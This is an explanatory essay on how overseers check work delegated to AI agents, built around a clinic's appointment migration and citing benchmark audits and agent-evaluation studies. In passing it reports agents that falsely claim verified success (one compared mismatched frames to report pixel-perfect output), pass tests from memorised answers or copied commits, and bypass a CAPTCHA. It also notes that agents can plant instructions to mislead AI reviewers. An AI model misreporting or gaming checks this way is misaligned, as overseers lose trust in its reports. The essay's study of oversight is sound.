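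Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models*, make the missing premise explicit. Their models give each alternative way of achieving a goal its own label, R. With G for the goal and s1 to sn for the steps and assumptions that make up one alternative, the encoding has three parts:

- R ↔ (s1 ∧ ... ∧ sn). An alternative has been carried out exactly when all its parts hold.
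- R → G. Carrying out an alternative achieves the goal.
- G → (R1 ∨ ... ∨ Rm). If the goal has been achieved, someone carried out at least one of the listed alternatives.

They call the last formula "closed world", and it means, in effect, that the list of alternatives is complete. Without it, a failed step cannot show that the goal failed.

In the clinic example, let G be the narrower goal that the appointments are in the new system, and let R1 mean that the file was exported, converted and imported. If the conversion failed, R1 is false. If R1 is the only plan on the list, the closed-world formula is G → R1, so G is also false. But if the list also contains R2, which means that the file was exported and imported directly, the formula is G → (R1 ∨ R2), and R2 could still be true. A failed export would rule out both plans. So a failed step shows that the parent task failed if the step belongs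 to every plan on the list and the list is complete.

It is hard to be sure of completeness. If a receptionist typed the appointments in by hand, the export was not necessary either. The overseer is assuming that nobody got the appointments into the new system in some other way, and should write down this background assumption like any other. Nguyen and colleagues' main example, a system for scheduling meetings, contains a similar assumption. The system has three ways to find a room (a local one, a partner institution, or a hotel or convention centre), so a fully booked building rules out only one of them. But it has only one way to schedule a meeting, which includes collecting everyone's timetables. The model therefore treats the timetables as necessary, although in a real office a director can announce a time without them and expect people to turn up.

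Sometimes the overseer can avoid listing plans by showing that the goal is impossible without the step. For example, nobody can text a patient without the patient's phone number, whatever the plan. A missing number is what van Lamsweerde calls an obstacle, because it rules out the goal by itself.

The overseer also has to distinguish a step that never got done from an attempt that failed. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents recover from errors by retrying or taking another path, so an error message in the log may not explain a failure. The paper tested simple rules, which checked only the status of each step, on runs already known to have failed. The rules detected 56.8% of 44 failed runs in one set and 31.0% of 29 in another, so in many failed runs no step's status revealed the failure. Both sets are small, and because they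 contain only failed runs, they cannot show how often a step error is a false alarm.

### What a completed necessary step is worth

Suppose that s really is necessary for G. Every case in which G is true is then a case in which s is true, so the probability of both together is just P(G), and

P(G given s) = P(G and s) / P(s) = P(G) / P(s).

Suppose that 60 of 100 similar jobs succeed and that 80 complete the step, including all 60 that succeed. Completing the step then raises the overseer's confidence in success from 60% to 60/80, or 75%, while failing it lowers that confidence to zero. The check rejects 20 of the 40 bad jobs, and an early check does so before anyone has spent time on their remaining steps.

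How much a pass is worth depends on how often jobs fail the step. If 99 of the 100 jobs complete it, a pass raises the probability only from 60% to about 61%. Switching the reminders on is probably a step like this, since it takes one click and rarely goes wrong. If only 62 jobs complete the step, a pass raises the probability to about 97%. P(s) cannot be lower than P(G), and if the two are equal, the step is in effect sufficient too. An overseer with time to check one necessary step should therefore pick the one that jobs fail most often. (Combining several such checks is harder, because steps often fail together.)

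The formula is sensitive to whether s is necessary. Suppose that 3 of the 60 successful jobs did not complete s. Then 57 of the 80 jobs that completed s succeeded (about 71%), as did 3 of the 20 that did not complete it (15%). An overseer who still rejects all 20 discards three good results.

### When tests demand one particular solution

This mistake can have serious consequences in software benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects. For each task, a model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and the fix must pass every test to succeed. The tests mostly come from the original programmer's change, so they can require other solutions to match a detail of that programmer's solution.

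OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks. They were the ones that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

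| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| "Narrow" tests that insist on particular implementation details | 35.5% |
| "Wide" tests that check for functions the description never requested | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

The 138 audited tasks were ones that a strong model often failed, not a random sample. Faulty tasks are hard to pass, so this selection would tend to include more of them. The 59.4% is 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. The real share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

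In one example of narrow tests, the task was to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. The tests import a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the original programmer wrote but the task description does not mention. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check whether its solution works, even though only the original programmer's solution needed that name.

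The wide tests check for work that the parent task didn't request. In one case, the original programmer's change fixed three separate problems in a mathematical function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often made the requested fix correctly and still failed the tests.

Unneeded requirements can also let agents pass for the wrong reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes, so passing that test was better evidence of having seen the answer than of programming skill.

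OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so the estimate depends somewhat on who reviews the tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable and mentions tests that require exact class names.

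The later OpenAI audit renames the "wide tests" category "underspecified prompts", which places the fault in the instructions instead of the check. This seems right in many cases, because an overseer may legitimately want all three problems fixed but has to say so. The audit also found the opposite flaw, where tests leave out part of the requested feature and let incomplete work pass. Human reviewers gave this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Deleting requirements alone would therefore not repair these tests, because some tasks need more requirements.

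### Agents that take another route

Agents that browse websites or handle customer requests have even more ways to reach a result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. It generally recommends grading what the agent produced instead. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks, but still recommends that a reviewer, such as a language model, judge whether the agent's steps were safe.

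For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents built on four models from 2024 and early 2025, and had experts judge whether each run succeeded. The rule-based checks from the benchmarks that supplied the tasks recognized only 55.9% of the successful runs. In one task, a user asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the park's name. This rule is too strict about the form of the answer, while a check on sub-tasks can be too strict about the route to it. In both cases, someone has mistaken a feature of the reference solution for a condition of success.

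Such errors can also change which agent looks better. On the WebArena benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate was 29.5% under the rules and 33.3% according to the experts, while GPT-4o's was 25.6% under the rules and 42.3% according to the experts. An overseer who relied on the rules would have picked the weaker agent.

More flexible checks can wrongly pass more runs. When Lù and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, it recognized 83.1% of the successful runs, but only 69.8% of the runs it passed had really succeeded, compared with 83.8% for the rules. The better choice depends on whether redoing good work or accepting bad work does more harm. At the clinic, accepting bad work is worse because patients miss their appointments, while redoing good work only means a needless second import.

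Other researchers still check the route but accept more than one. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticizes existing methods for relying mostly on a single reference path, which penalizes legitimate exploration. *AgentLens* (2026) merges many passing runs of a programming task into one graph, in which each path from start to finish is a known good solution. It treats equivalent actions as the same, such as searching for the same text with two different search programs. The graph may still be incomplete, so a run that leaves it may be wrong or a solution nobody has recorded.

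*DetourBench* (2026) sets its tasks in environments that software can search, so a search can find the smallest number of actions that completes each task within the rules. Reference routes written by people show that a route is acceptable, but not that it is the shortest. An agent that reports finishing in fewer actions than this minimum must have broken a rule or not finished. The overseer therefore has a necessary condition for success that doesn't require any particular step, but few delegated tasks have an environment small enough to search.

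### When to prescribe steps anyway

An overseer may still have good reasons to require a particular method. If both of the clinic's branches follow the same five steps, the manager knows where to find each record and can compare the two moves, and staff can take over halfway through. An agent that invents a new method each time may get equally good results, but someone has to work out what it did before checking it.

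How an agent reached a result also matters when a correct result would prove little. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a system that collects model runs for an agent to learn from. The agent producing these runs already has the right answer and could just repeat it, so the system rejects any run that reaches the answer without using the appropriate tools and working through valid steps. Benchmarks have a similar problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. A copied fix may work, but it doesn't show whether the model could write one, which is what the test was meant to measure.

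One of Anthropic's examples is harder to classify. In a simulated booking task, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. Whether the failure was unfair depends on who the overseer is. A customer wants the flight, but an airline may want its agents to follow the policy for its own sake and is unlikely to welcome one that looks for loopholes.

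The same guide gives example checks for an agent that handles refunds, including one that requires the agent to verify the customer's identity. A refund can reach the right person without that step, but a company has good reason to require it every time. Another example, for a programming agent, requires calls to tools that read files, edit files and run tests. An agent could make the same edit through a command line, so requiring the editing tool makes sense only if the overseer wants edits to go through it, for instance because the tool logs them.

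The agent needs to know everything the overseer requires. Anthropic warns that an agent can fail through no fault of its own if a task asks for a script without saying where to put it and the test looks in only one place. The `get_annotation` test would have been fair if the description had asked for a function with that name, perhaps because other programs were going to use it.

The clinic's manager could write the reason beside each step before delegating the work:

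| Sub-task | Why it is on the list | What to do if the agent omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Export the appointments | Plans that move a file need it | Ask how the appointments reached the new system |
| Convert the file | The new system may not read the old format | Accept the omission if the direct import worked |
| Import the file | Plans that move a file need it | Ask how the appointments reached the new system |
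| Compare the record counts | The manager wants this record for every move | Have the agent do it, even if the reminders are correct |
| Switch reminders on | The new system sends nothing until someone does this | Treat the parent task as failed unless someone else switched them on |

An agent that takes another route should report it, because the manager checked whether the original steps were sufficient, and that check may not cover the new ones. For example, a direct connection between the databases lets an agent skip the export and conversion. But if the export filtered out cancelled appointments and the connection copies everything, patients will get reminders for appointments they have cancelled.

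## Checking that each sub-task was done

So far we have assumed that every sub-task marked complete was actually done. The overseer sees only a check mark, and in many systems the agent assigned the sub-task also sets that mark.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of AI agents, calls an agent's work "verifiable" if people can check its success, its compliance with policy and its important side effects using evidence "outside the model's own narrative". By that standard, asking the agent whether it is sure does not help verify its work. The overseer needs other evidence, and each kind misses different errors.

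### Five grades of evidence

Take the clinic's third step, importing the file, and suppose that the file holds 1,240 appointments.

| Evidence | For the import step | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | "I imported all 1,240 appointments" | The agent never ran the import, or misread an error message |
| A log of the action | The new system recorded an import on Thursday at 14:10 that ended without an error | The agent imported the file into the practice copy that staff use for training |
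| The artefact produced | An import report lists 1,240 accepted appointments | The system put 30 of them on hold because their doctor has no account yet |
| The resulting state, read independently | A colleague logs in to the new system and compares 50 appointments with the old one | One of the other 1,190 appointments is wrong |
| The effect on whoever depends on it | On Monday the receptionists find every arriving patient on the day's list | Appointments later in the month are wrong |

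A log's value as evidence depends on who writes it. If the new system records the import itself and the agent cannot edit the record, the log is good evidence that an import ran. The agent's own account may be only a longer version of its claim that it did the work. Even a perfect log records only the action, and Zhu and Cai point out that an agent can make the correct tool call without having permission for it and without bringing about the intended state.

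Logs can also make finished work look unfinished. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five language models in several harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and decide when a run ends. In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to move the text in an image to the left. Its image editor hung, so the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout. But the editor had already written the output image, and it was correct.

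In the clinic's fourth step, the agent compares the record counts and reports the result, so the manager has only the agent's claim about the state of the new system. The manager could check the counts independently by opening both systems, but this would verify very little, because the counts would match even if the conversion had turned 4 March into 3 April.

Evidence further down the table is usually stronger, but it doesn't replace the log. In another task Li and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to solve the test. Two runs ended there and scored zero. In the third, the harness automatically sent a message to continue, and the agent installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and completed the task. Anyone who looked only at the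 results would have preferred the third run, though many overseers would not have allowed the agent to solve the CAPTCHA itself.

An agent can't easily misreport the effect of its work on other people, but that effect appears last. The receptionists would discover that a patient had been left out only when she arrived at the desk. Waiting for the effect is reasonable if a mistake, such as a misspelled street name, is still easy to fix at that point, but it is a poor way to find out that patients have the wrong date.

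### How completion claims fail

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of hard tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Tests that the agents cannot see then grade the result. Li and colleagues reviewed all 45 failed runs of Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness on 63 tasks from version 4 of the benchmark. Ten of the runs stopped without a final report. In the other 35, the agent ended with a report stating that it had verified every requirement.

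In three of those runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but dismissed it as a fault in its own test program, something it had already fixed, or behaviour that was there before it started. Each time, the grader then failed the item that the agent had dismissed.

The review covers one model in one harness, with one run per task, and does not compare these reports with those from the 18 successful runs. If all the successful runs ended with the same claim, it was true in 18 of 53 cases (34%), compared with a 29% success rate across all runs, so it would have been almost useless for telling successful runs from failed ones. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time can make the same claim after every run and usually be right, but the overseer's confidence should then come from the agent's past results rather than the claim.

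Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the agent having to invent its own tests, because no harness shows it the real ones. One task was to design a chip for an 8-bit game console whose video output had to match a reference picture pixel by pixel. The agent wrote a software model of the console and compared the chip's output with it. Repairing defects cut the mismatch by a factor of more than 100 but did not eliminate it. The agent then compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its software model, got a mismatch of zero and reported a pixel-perfect result. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In a different harness, the same AI model reached zero mismatch by repairing the remaining defect and passed.

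Telling an agent to check again does little good if it repeats the same check. openJiuwen prompts the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes, and it sent this prompt in 54 of the 63 tasks. The prompt did not decide the outcome in any of the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues compared closely. On the console task, the agent spent seven more turns on the same comparison and reported success again. An overseer would do better to ask which two things the agent compared, because somebody who knows the task can question a specific answer like "frame 40 with frame 60" but not a general assurance like "I have verified everything".

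Different models seem to fail at checking in different ways. Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CLI-Universe*, ran several models twice on each task of Terminal-Bench 2. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, then assigned each failed run one main cause from a list of nine. For the four large models in the study, causes to do with checking, including stopping too early, accounted for 47% to 60% of the failures. The two models that differed most were these:

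| Main cause, as a share of the model's failed runs | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's check was too shallow to find the fault | 36% | 10% |
| The agent made no check, or an incorrect one | 20% | 47% |

Hua and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex tends to skip the check altogether. Their category can't quite show this, because it also includes runs in which the agent checked incorrectly. Any run that ends in a false claim of success also has at least two causes, the original mistake and the check that missed it, and choosing the main one is a matter of judgement. The percentages are shares of each model's failures, so they don't show which model lets more faults through overall.

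The distinction is still useful to an overseer, who can easily spot a skipped check because it is missing from the log. A shallow check looks like proper work until someone reads what it covered. At the clinic, an agent's check would be shallow if it opened the new system, saw a full calendar for next week and reported that the import worked.

### Checks that come too late

Agents also tend to leave checking until the end. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 193 runs on 45 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, using five combinations of models and harnesses. GPT-5.5 estimated how much of the agent's output at each step went into planning, acting, checking and other activities. Checking took up at most 14% of the output. It was nearly absent early in the runs and peaked in the last fifth.

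Shen and colleagues then ranked the runs by the share of output spent on checking. In the lowest third, 36% of the runs passed, compared with 74% in the highest third, and every run that passed included some checking. This is only a correlation. A run that is going badly may spend its time on repairs and never reach the checks, while an easy task may leave plenty of time for them. The ranking also pools combinations with pass rates from 41% to 63%, so differences between combinations may explain part of the gap.

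A better argument for checking early is that mistakes get harder to fix later. If the manager finds the wrong dates right after the conversion, the agent only has to run it again. After the import, somebody must first remove or correct the wrong appointments. Once the reminders are on, some patients may already have received a wrong date, and someone has to phone them.

Some evidence is also available only for a limited time. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to repair faulty spreadsheet formulas and document the errors before and after the repair. One agent took an initial screenshot but edited the spreadsheet before documenting the rest, so the record was incomplete and no later check could fix that. The receptionists likewise keep changing the contents of the clinic's old system, so anyone who wants to compare the exported file with the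 system as it was at noon on Thursday has to do so straight away or save a copy.

### A separate auditor

In the system that Ma and colleagues built, an agent's claim is never enough to complete a sub-task. Language models play three roles:

- The manager writes a contract for one sub-task, which sets out the goal, the criteria for accepting the work and the limits on what may change.
- The executor does the work and reports on it.
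- The auditor inspects the computer and reports what it finds.

The manager marks the sub-task complete only if the audit supports it. The manager has no access to the computer, so it cannot approve the work after a quick look.

The auditor doesn't see the executor's reasoning. It may use the executor's report to find the right files, but it must find its own evidence that the work meets the criteria. It also must not change anything that matters to the task. If the system detects such a change, the audit can no longer be used to mark the sub-task complete. This rule is sensible because an auditor that repaired faults would end up approving its own work.

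One test task was to apply the right style to a document's headings using the word processor's own controls. An agent working without an auditor edited the file's code directly, saw that the headings looked right and stopped. It scored zero because it had not used the required method. In the audited run, the executor used the controls, and the auditor then read the file's code to confirm the style of all 15 headings. That run scored 0.89 out of 1. The written contract may have helped as much as the audit, since the executor had already followed the required method before the audit began.

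With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, the system raised the pass rate from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, whose tasks combine graphical programs with the command line. The auditor accounted for 38% of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which users usually pay for) on Terminal-Bench and 19% on WeaveBench. Overall, the system used 2.3 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench, so auditing does not always make a task more expensive.

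These comparisons don't isolate the auditor's effect, because the system also adds a manager and gives the executor a fresh start on each sub-task. The gains also may not carry over to other agents. Shen and colleagues, who propose a rival system, ran this one with a simpler agent as the executor and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the system passed 57.3% of the tasks, the same as the simpler agent alone. On 51 hard programming tasks, it passed 11.8%, compared with 27.5% for the simpler agent alone.

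Another weakness is that Ma and colleagues normally used the same model for all three roles. The auditor starts fresh, without the executor's reasoning, but it still shares any misunderstandings that come with the model. If the model misreads 04/03 as 3 April, the executor will enter that date and the auditor will confirm it. For the clinic's import, a receptionist who compares the new calendar with the front desk's diary is a more independent auditor than a second copy of the agent.

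### Choosing the checks in advance

Shen and colleagues have the agent write down the conditions for accepting each sub-task when it splits a task, before work on that sub-task begins. When the work is ready, a program runs whatever checks it can. A language model that has not seen the earlier work then goes through the conditions one by one and must cite evidence for each. If a check fails, the agent gets the findings and tries again. The parent task also has to pass its own check, whereas the Marcus tool completes a parent task as soon as its sub-tasks are complete.

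With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system passed 71.9% of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, compared with 57.3% for the best single agent that Shen and colleagues tested. The system too differs from the single agents in several ways, so the gain may not come from the checks. It split only seven of the 45 tasks for which they report a count, so most of its checks covered a whole task rather than part of one.

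Choosing the condition in advance makes it harder to repeat the mistake on the console task, where the agent changed the comparison after seeing the results. The condition has to be specific, such as "frame 40 of the output matches frame 40 of the reference in every pixel", because "the output matches the reference" would have left the agent free to choose which frames to compare.

The drawback of writing conditions beforehand is that the writer cannot foresee everything the work will reveal. The clinic's manager might require that all 1,240 appointments appear in the new system, and only later learn that the system holds back appointments for doctors without accounts. Shen and colleagues address this by letting the agent propose up to four checks if the conditions are missing or incomplete. This is practical, but it gives the agent a say in how its own work is checked.

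An agent can influence a check in other ways, often without bad intent. It may choose which examples to compare, write the log that the overseer reads, or edit a file that the test relies on. But Tomašev and colleagues' list of the security risks of delegation includes agents that deliberately plant instructions in their work to mislead the AI model reviewing it.

The general remedy is to use a check that the agent cannot influence. The clinic's manager could choose the 50 appointments for the comparison after the import has finished, take them from the front desk's diary instead of the exported file, and look them up with a login that the agent does not have. Each precaution takes a few minutes.

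### Splitting a task until each piece can be checked

These methods need something definite to check. An auditor has little to go on when judging whether the agent wrote "a clear reminder". Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which such a task is split until each piece can be verified with the available checks. Before work starts, the two sides agree on a contract for each piece that specifies the required result and how it will be checked.

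Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to check a sub-task. The delegator can inspect the result, or pay a third party to inspect it. For some computations, the agent can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran a given program correctly. Several agents can also judge the result independently, with a reward for those who agree with the majority. Their agreement is weak evidence if they share a misunderstanding.

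Applied to the reminder, the principle might produce four requirements:

- The message has at most 160 characters.
- It names the clinic.
- It gives the date and time of the appointment.
- It gives a phone number for changes.

A simple program can check that the message includes all four items: the clinic's name, the date, the time and a number to call for changes. "Hill Street Clinic: 04/03 at 9:30. Changes: 555 0142" passes, but some patients will turn up on the wrong day because "04/03" can mean April 3 or March 4. The message was also supposed to be clear, and that requirement was lost when the task was split into these four checks.

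Smaller sub-tasks are easier to check, but every split adds another chance that completing the pieces won't complete the whole task. Five steps in a row have four handovers and ten pairs of steps that might affect each other. If the overseer divides each step in two, there are nine handovers and 45 pairs. Most of these will be harmless, but checking a single sub-task doesn't cover any of them. After each split, the overseer therefore has to check again that the new pieces are sufficient for the task they replaced.

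Splitting a task is worthwhile when the pieces are much easier to check than the whole and fit together simply. For example, the agent can convert the appointments one month at a time, and the manager can check each month separately, because every appointment belongs to exactly one month. Splitting works badly for the wording of the reminder, because it would be quicker to show the whole message to five patients and ask them when they would come.

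Dividing a task into more pieces also means more checks. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people asked to verify too many small steps may start approving them without looking properly. They also note that negotiating contracts and verifying results can cost more than a small task is worth, so a delegator should carry out short, routine and unimportant tasks without the full procedure. For some work, such as handling health data, they would make certain checks compulsory whatever the cost.

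### Attestations along a chain of delegation

An agent may pass on part of the work it was given. Suppose the clinic's manager (A) gives the move to an agent (B), and B hires a specialist service (C) to convert the file. A has no contract with C and may not be able to see C's work. B may even prefer not to reveal who C is.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that A check B's own work, such as the export and the import, and also check that B properly verified C's work. To make this possible, B sends A an attestation, a signed statement about C's work such as "C completed the conversion on Thursday to the agreed specification."

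The cryptographic signature proves that someone with B's key signed this exact statement. If the statement is false, B will find it hard to deny having made it. A can then hold B liable for the damage, and B can try to recover its losses from C. This gives B a good reason to be careful, but compensation comes too late to remind a patient who has already missed her appointment.

The signature does not prove that the statement is true. B may have checked only that the converted file opens, or may not have checked at all. C may also have met an inadequate specification, such as one that didn't say whether the day or the month comes first. An attestation also describes the work only at the time of signing, and someone may have changed the file since.

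Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that A must be able to trust B's ability to verify, and suggest that a trusted third party certify how B monitors its suppliers. Such a certificate makes a careless check less likely, but it covers B's usual procedure and cannot show that B followed it in a particular case.

Unlike a signature, a cryptographic proof of the computation could show that C ran a particular conversion program correctly on a particular file, even without revealing the patients' data. A would then not have to take anyone's word that the conversion was done as described, but would still need to know that the program handles dates correctly and that the file was the right one.

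In a longer chain, A receives a summary of a summary. If C passes some of the work to D, A depends on B having checked that C checked D, and details are likely to get lost. Tomašev and colleagues give an example of a report B might sign, which says that a sub-task is complete with a quality score of 0.87. A reader cannot tell whether the missing 0.13 reflects untidy formatting or patients given the wrong appointment.

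A can reduce this dependence by asking for evidence along with the signature. The manager could pick 20 appointments from the old system and have B send the matching rows of C's converted file. If the conversion routinely swapped day and month, the manager would probably see it within a few minutes, without relying on B's account of its own check.

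## Checking that finished sub-tasks still hold at the end

A check shows only that a sub-task was complete when the check ran. The parent task usually needs the result later, and another step may undo it in the meantime.

Suppose the clinic's import worked. Each of the 1,240 appointments arrived with the patient's number, which the new system uses to look up a phone number when a reminder is due. On Thursday afternoon a receptionist compared 50 appointments with the front desk's diary and found no mistakes. On Friday the agent ran a clean-up to delete data left over from the move, which also deleted the patient numbers. The calendar still looks right and the record counts still match, but the new system can no longer look up the phone numbers it needs to text reminders. The agent truthfully reported both the import and the clean-up as done.

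### Causal links and threats

Researchers in automated planning deal with this problem by recording *causal links*. A causal link connects a step that produces a condition to a later step that needs it. In the clinic, one link is:

import → (each appointment has a patient number) → send reminders

A step *threatens* the link if it would remove the condition and the plan allows it to run between the other two steps. The clean-up threatens this link.

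McAllester and Rosenblitt's *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (1991) bases its planning algorithm on NONLIN, an older planner that used causal links. Planners of this kind leave the order of two steps open unless it matters, so one plan may permit many orders. The algorithm gives every condition a link and removes any threats to those links, so it does not have to work out whether each condition would hold in every order. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026) states that a plan is valid if causal links support everything its steps need and no step threatens a link. Any order that the plan permits will then work.

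The usual way to remove a threat is to move the threatening step before the producer or after the consumer. (Planners call these moves "promotion" and "demotion", but they disagree about which is which.) Neither is convenient for the clinic. There is nothing to clean up before the import, and moving the cleanup after the consumer would mean waiting weeks, until the new system has sent the reminder for the last imported appointment.

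*Resolving Threats to Unsafe Links* lists another standard method, separation, which makes the step act on different things from those the link protects. For example, the agent could delete only the temporary files. The same page describes blocking the circumstances in which a step does damage. If the clean-up program deletes patient numbers only when someone ticks "remove personal data", the agent can leave the box unticked. The agent could also restore the numbers afterwards from the exported file, but that would be too late for any reminder that fell due in between.

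Planners often treat the initial state as a first step that produces every condition true at the start, and the goal as a last step whose conditions must be true at the end. This is useful for overseers too, because it links background assumptions, such as the phone numbers on file, to the reminders in the same way as the import.

Classical planners also assume that nothing changes except through the plan's own steps, which is rarely true in an office. The receptionists who kept booking on Friday threatened the link between the export and the reminders. Programmers who share code with an agent cause similar problems. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests this by inserting incorrect edits, as if from the user, while an agent works on the code. It concludes that agents need to recognize such changes, reconcile them with the task and recheck the affected behaviour.

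### What each stated result has to include

Program verification, the practice of proving that software does what it should, has a rule for joining steps. The notation {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before step S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. The rule is:

If {P} S1 {Q} and {Q} S2 {R}, then {P} S1 followed by S2 {R}.

The result of the first step has to supply what the second step needs. It may promise more than that, but not less. Here are three statements about the clinic, all of them true:

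- {The converted file is complete} import {every appointment in the file is in the new system with its patient number}
- {The import has finished} clean up {no leftover data remains}
- {Every appointment has its patient number, and reminders are on} send reminders {every patient with an appointment in the system gets one}

The second and third statements do not join, because "no leftover data remains" implies nothing about patient numbers. To join them, someone has to show that the clean-up ends with both no leftover data and every patient number still in place. Anyone who tries to confirm this will find that it is false.

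So the stated result of a sub-task should include any condition that a later step needs, even one that the sub-task is only supposed to leave unchanged. People seldom write such conditions down, partly because a step should leave so many things unchanged. Causal links keep the list short, since it only has to include conditions that a later step uses.

The rule also assumes that nothing happens between S1 and S2, so it does not cover agents working at the same time. Suppose one agent imports appointments while another merges duplicate patient records. The first agent looks up a patient and finds record number 812. The second merges record 812 into record 640 and deletes 812. The first then saves the appointment under 812, which no longer belongs to anyone. Each agent followed its instructions, and the fault appears only if the steps happen in that order, so a trial run may well miss it.

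Parallel work therefore needs a guarantee of *non-interference*, meaning that no action by one agent may make false a condition the other relies on while it works. Testing every possible order is impractical, because two agents with ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways. If each step relies on one condition, checking for interference takes only 200 comparisons, 100 for each agent's steps against the other's conditions. It is simpler still to give the agents separate data, for instance by finishing the merge before the import starts.

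### Unstated constraints on a sub-goal

Nobody told the agent to protect the patient numbers. One argument in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, is that every sub-goal in a larger plan carries constraints like this one, whether or not anyone states them.

Suppose someone wants only to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, they don't care if the oven melts. But if they still have to get cocoa powder, they can't let the oven melt or the eggs get smashed along the way, because the cake needs both. Getting cocoa matters only as part of baking the cake, so it must not make the rest of the baking much harder.

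The constraints are broader in a restaurant. A chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so they should avoid wasting ingredients or ruining tools that any likely dish might need. Other chefs work in the same kitchen and need to know where the eggs are, so part of the job is leaving things where they expect them or telling them about a change.

The next, more ambitious step in the argument starts from the fact that many different goals need the same things, such as clean plates, counter space and money. An agent might therefore avoid getting in other people's way without knowing what they ultimately want. If so, it might be possible to build an AI system whose goals all have the restraint of a sub-goal, with no unrestrained goal at the top.

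Critics replied that the chefs cooperate because they want the same restaurant to succeed. The argument's proposers concede that such a chef might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. One critic predicted that a system without a final goal would fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything. The proposers answered that it would do so only if this rarely interfered with other goals, because the constraints belong to the goals and not to a particular team. The critic found this clearer but still doubted that strict constraints would work, expecting them to be either brittle or paralysing. He preferred an agent that has a rough sense of how reversible its actions should be, and that stops and asks when an action might be less reversible than that. The proposers said they had used strict constraints mainly to illustrate the idea.

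Another objection is that a good plan sometimes has to hinder its own parts. A head chef who closes the kitchen for renovation stops the other chefs from working for a while, but the restaurant may benefit greatly. At the clinic, closing the old booking screen inconveniences the receptionists, but the move requires it. "Don't hinder the other sub-goals" can therefore only be a default, which someone who knows the parent task may override.

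Another objection was that the constraints would not make an agent gentle in law enforcement or war, where the purpose of a task is often to hinder someone else. A defender of the idea answered that many useful tasks, such as research, involve far fewer opponents.

Most of these objections concern the ambitious step. An overseer needs only the modest claim that sub-tasks of one plan should not wreck each other, which seems right. But an agent given a single sub-task may not know what the others need, and even if it knows, it may not take care.

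### What the overseer can pass on

An agent can protect the parent task by checking each action against it, but only if the agent knows what the parent task is. It can also make only small, local changes that are easy to reverse. This works even if the agent knows little about the rest of the plan, and it suits parallel work, where checking every combination of actions would take too long.

The clinic's manager can make both easier. "Clean up after the import" gives the agent almost no guidance. A better instruction would be: "Delete the temporary files from the move. The reminders use the patient numbers until the last imported appointment has passed, so don't change the appointment records. If anything else looks unnecessary, leave it and ask me." This covers the later step, the condition it needs and for how long, and what to do in a case the manager did not foresee.

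The manager can also give the agent a login that cannot edit appointment records. This protects the records even if the agent misreads the instruction, though it may also block legitimate work. The agent should report everything it changed, including changes that seemed harmless, because others may be relying on what it changed.

None of this helps with a dependency the manager doesn't know about. A clinic that has used the same software for ten years probably has several, such as a spreadsheet in the accounts office that reads patient numbers every month.

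### Changes that nobody listed

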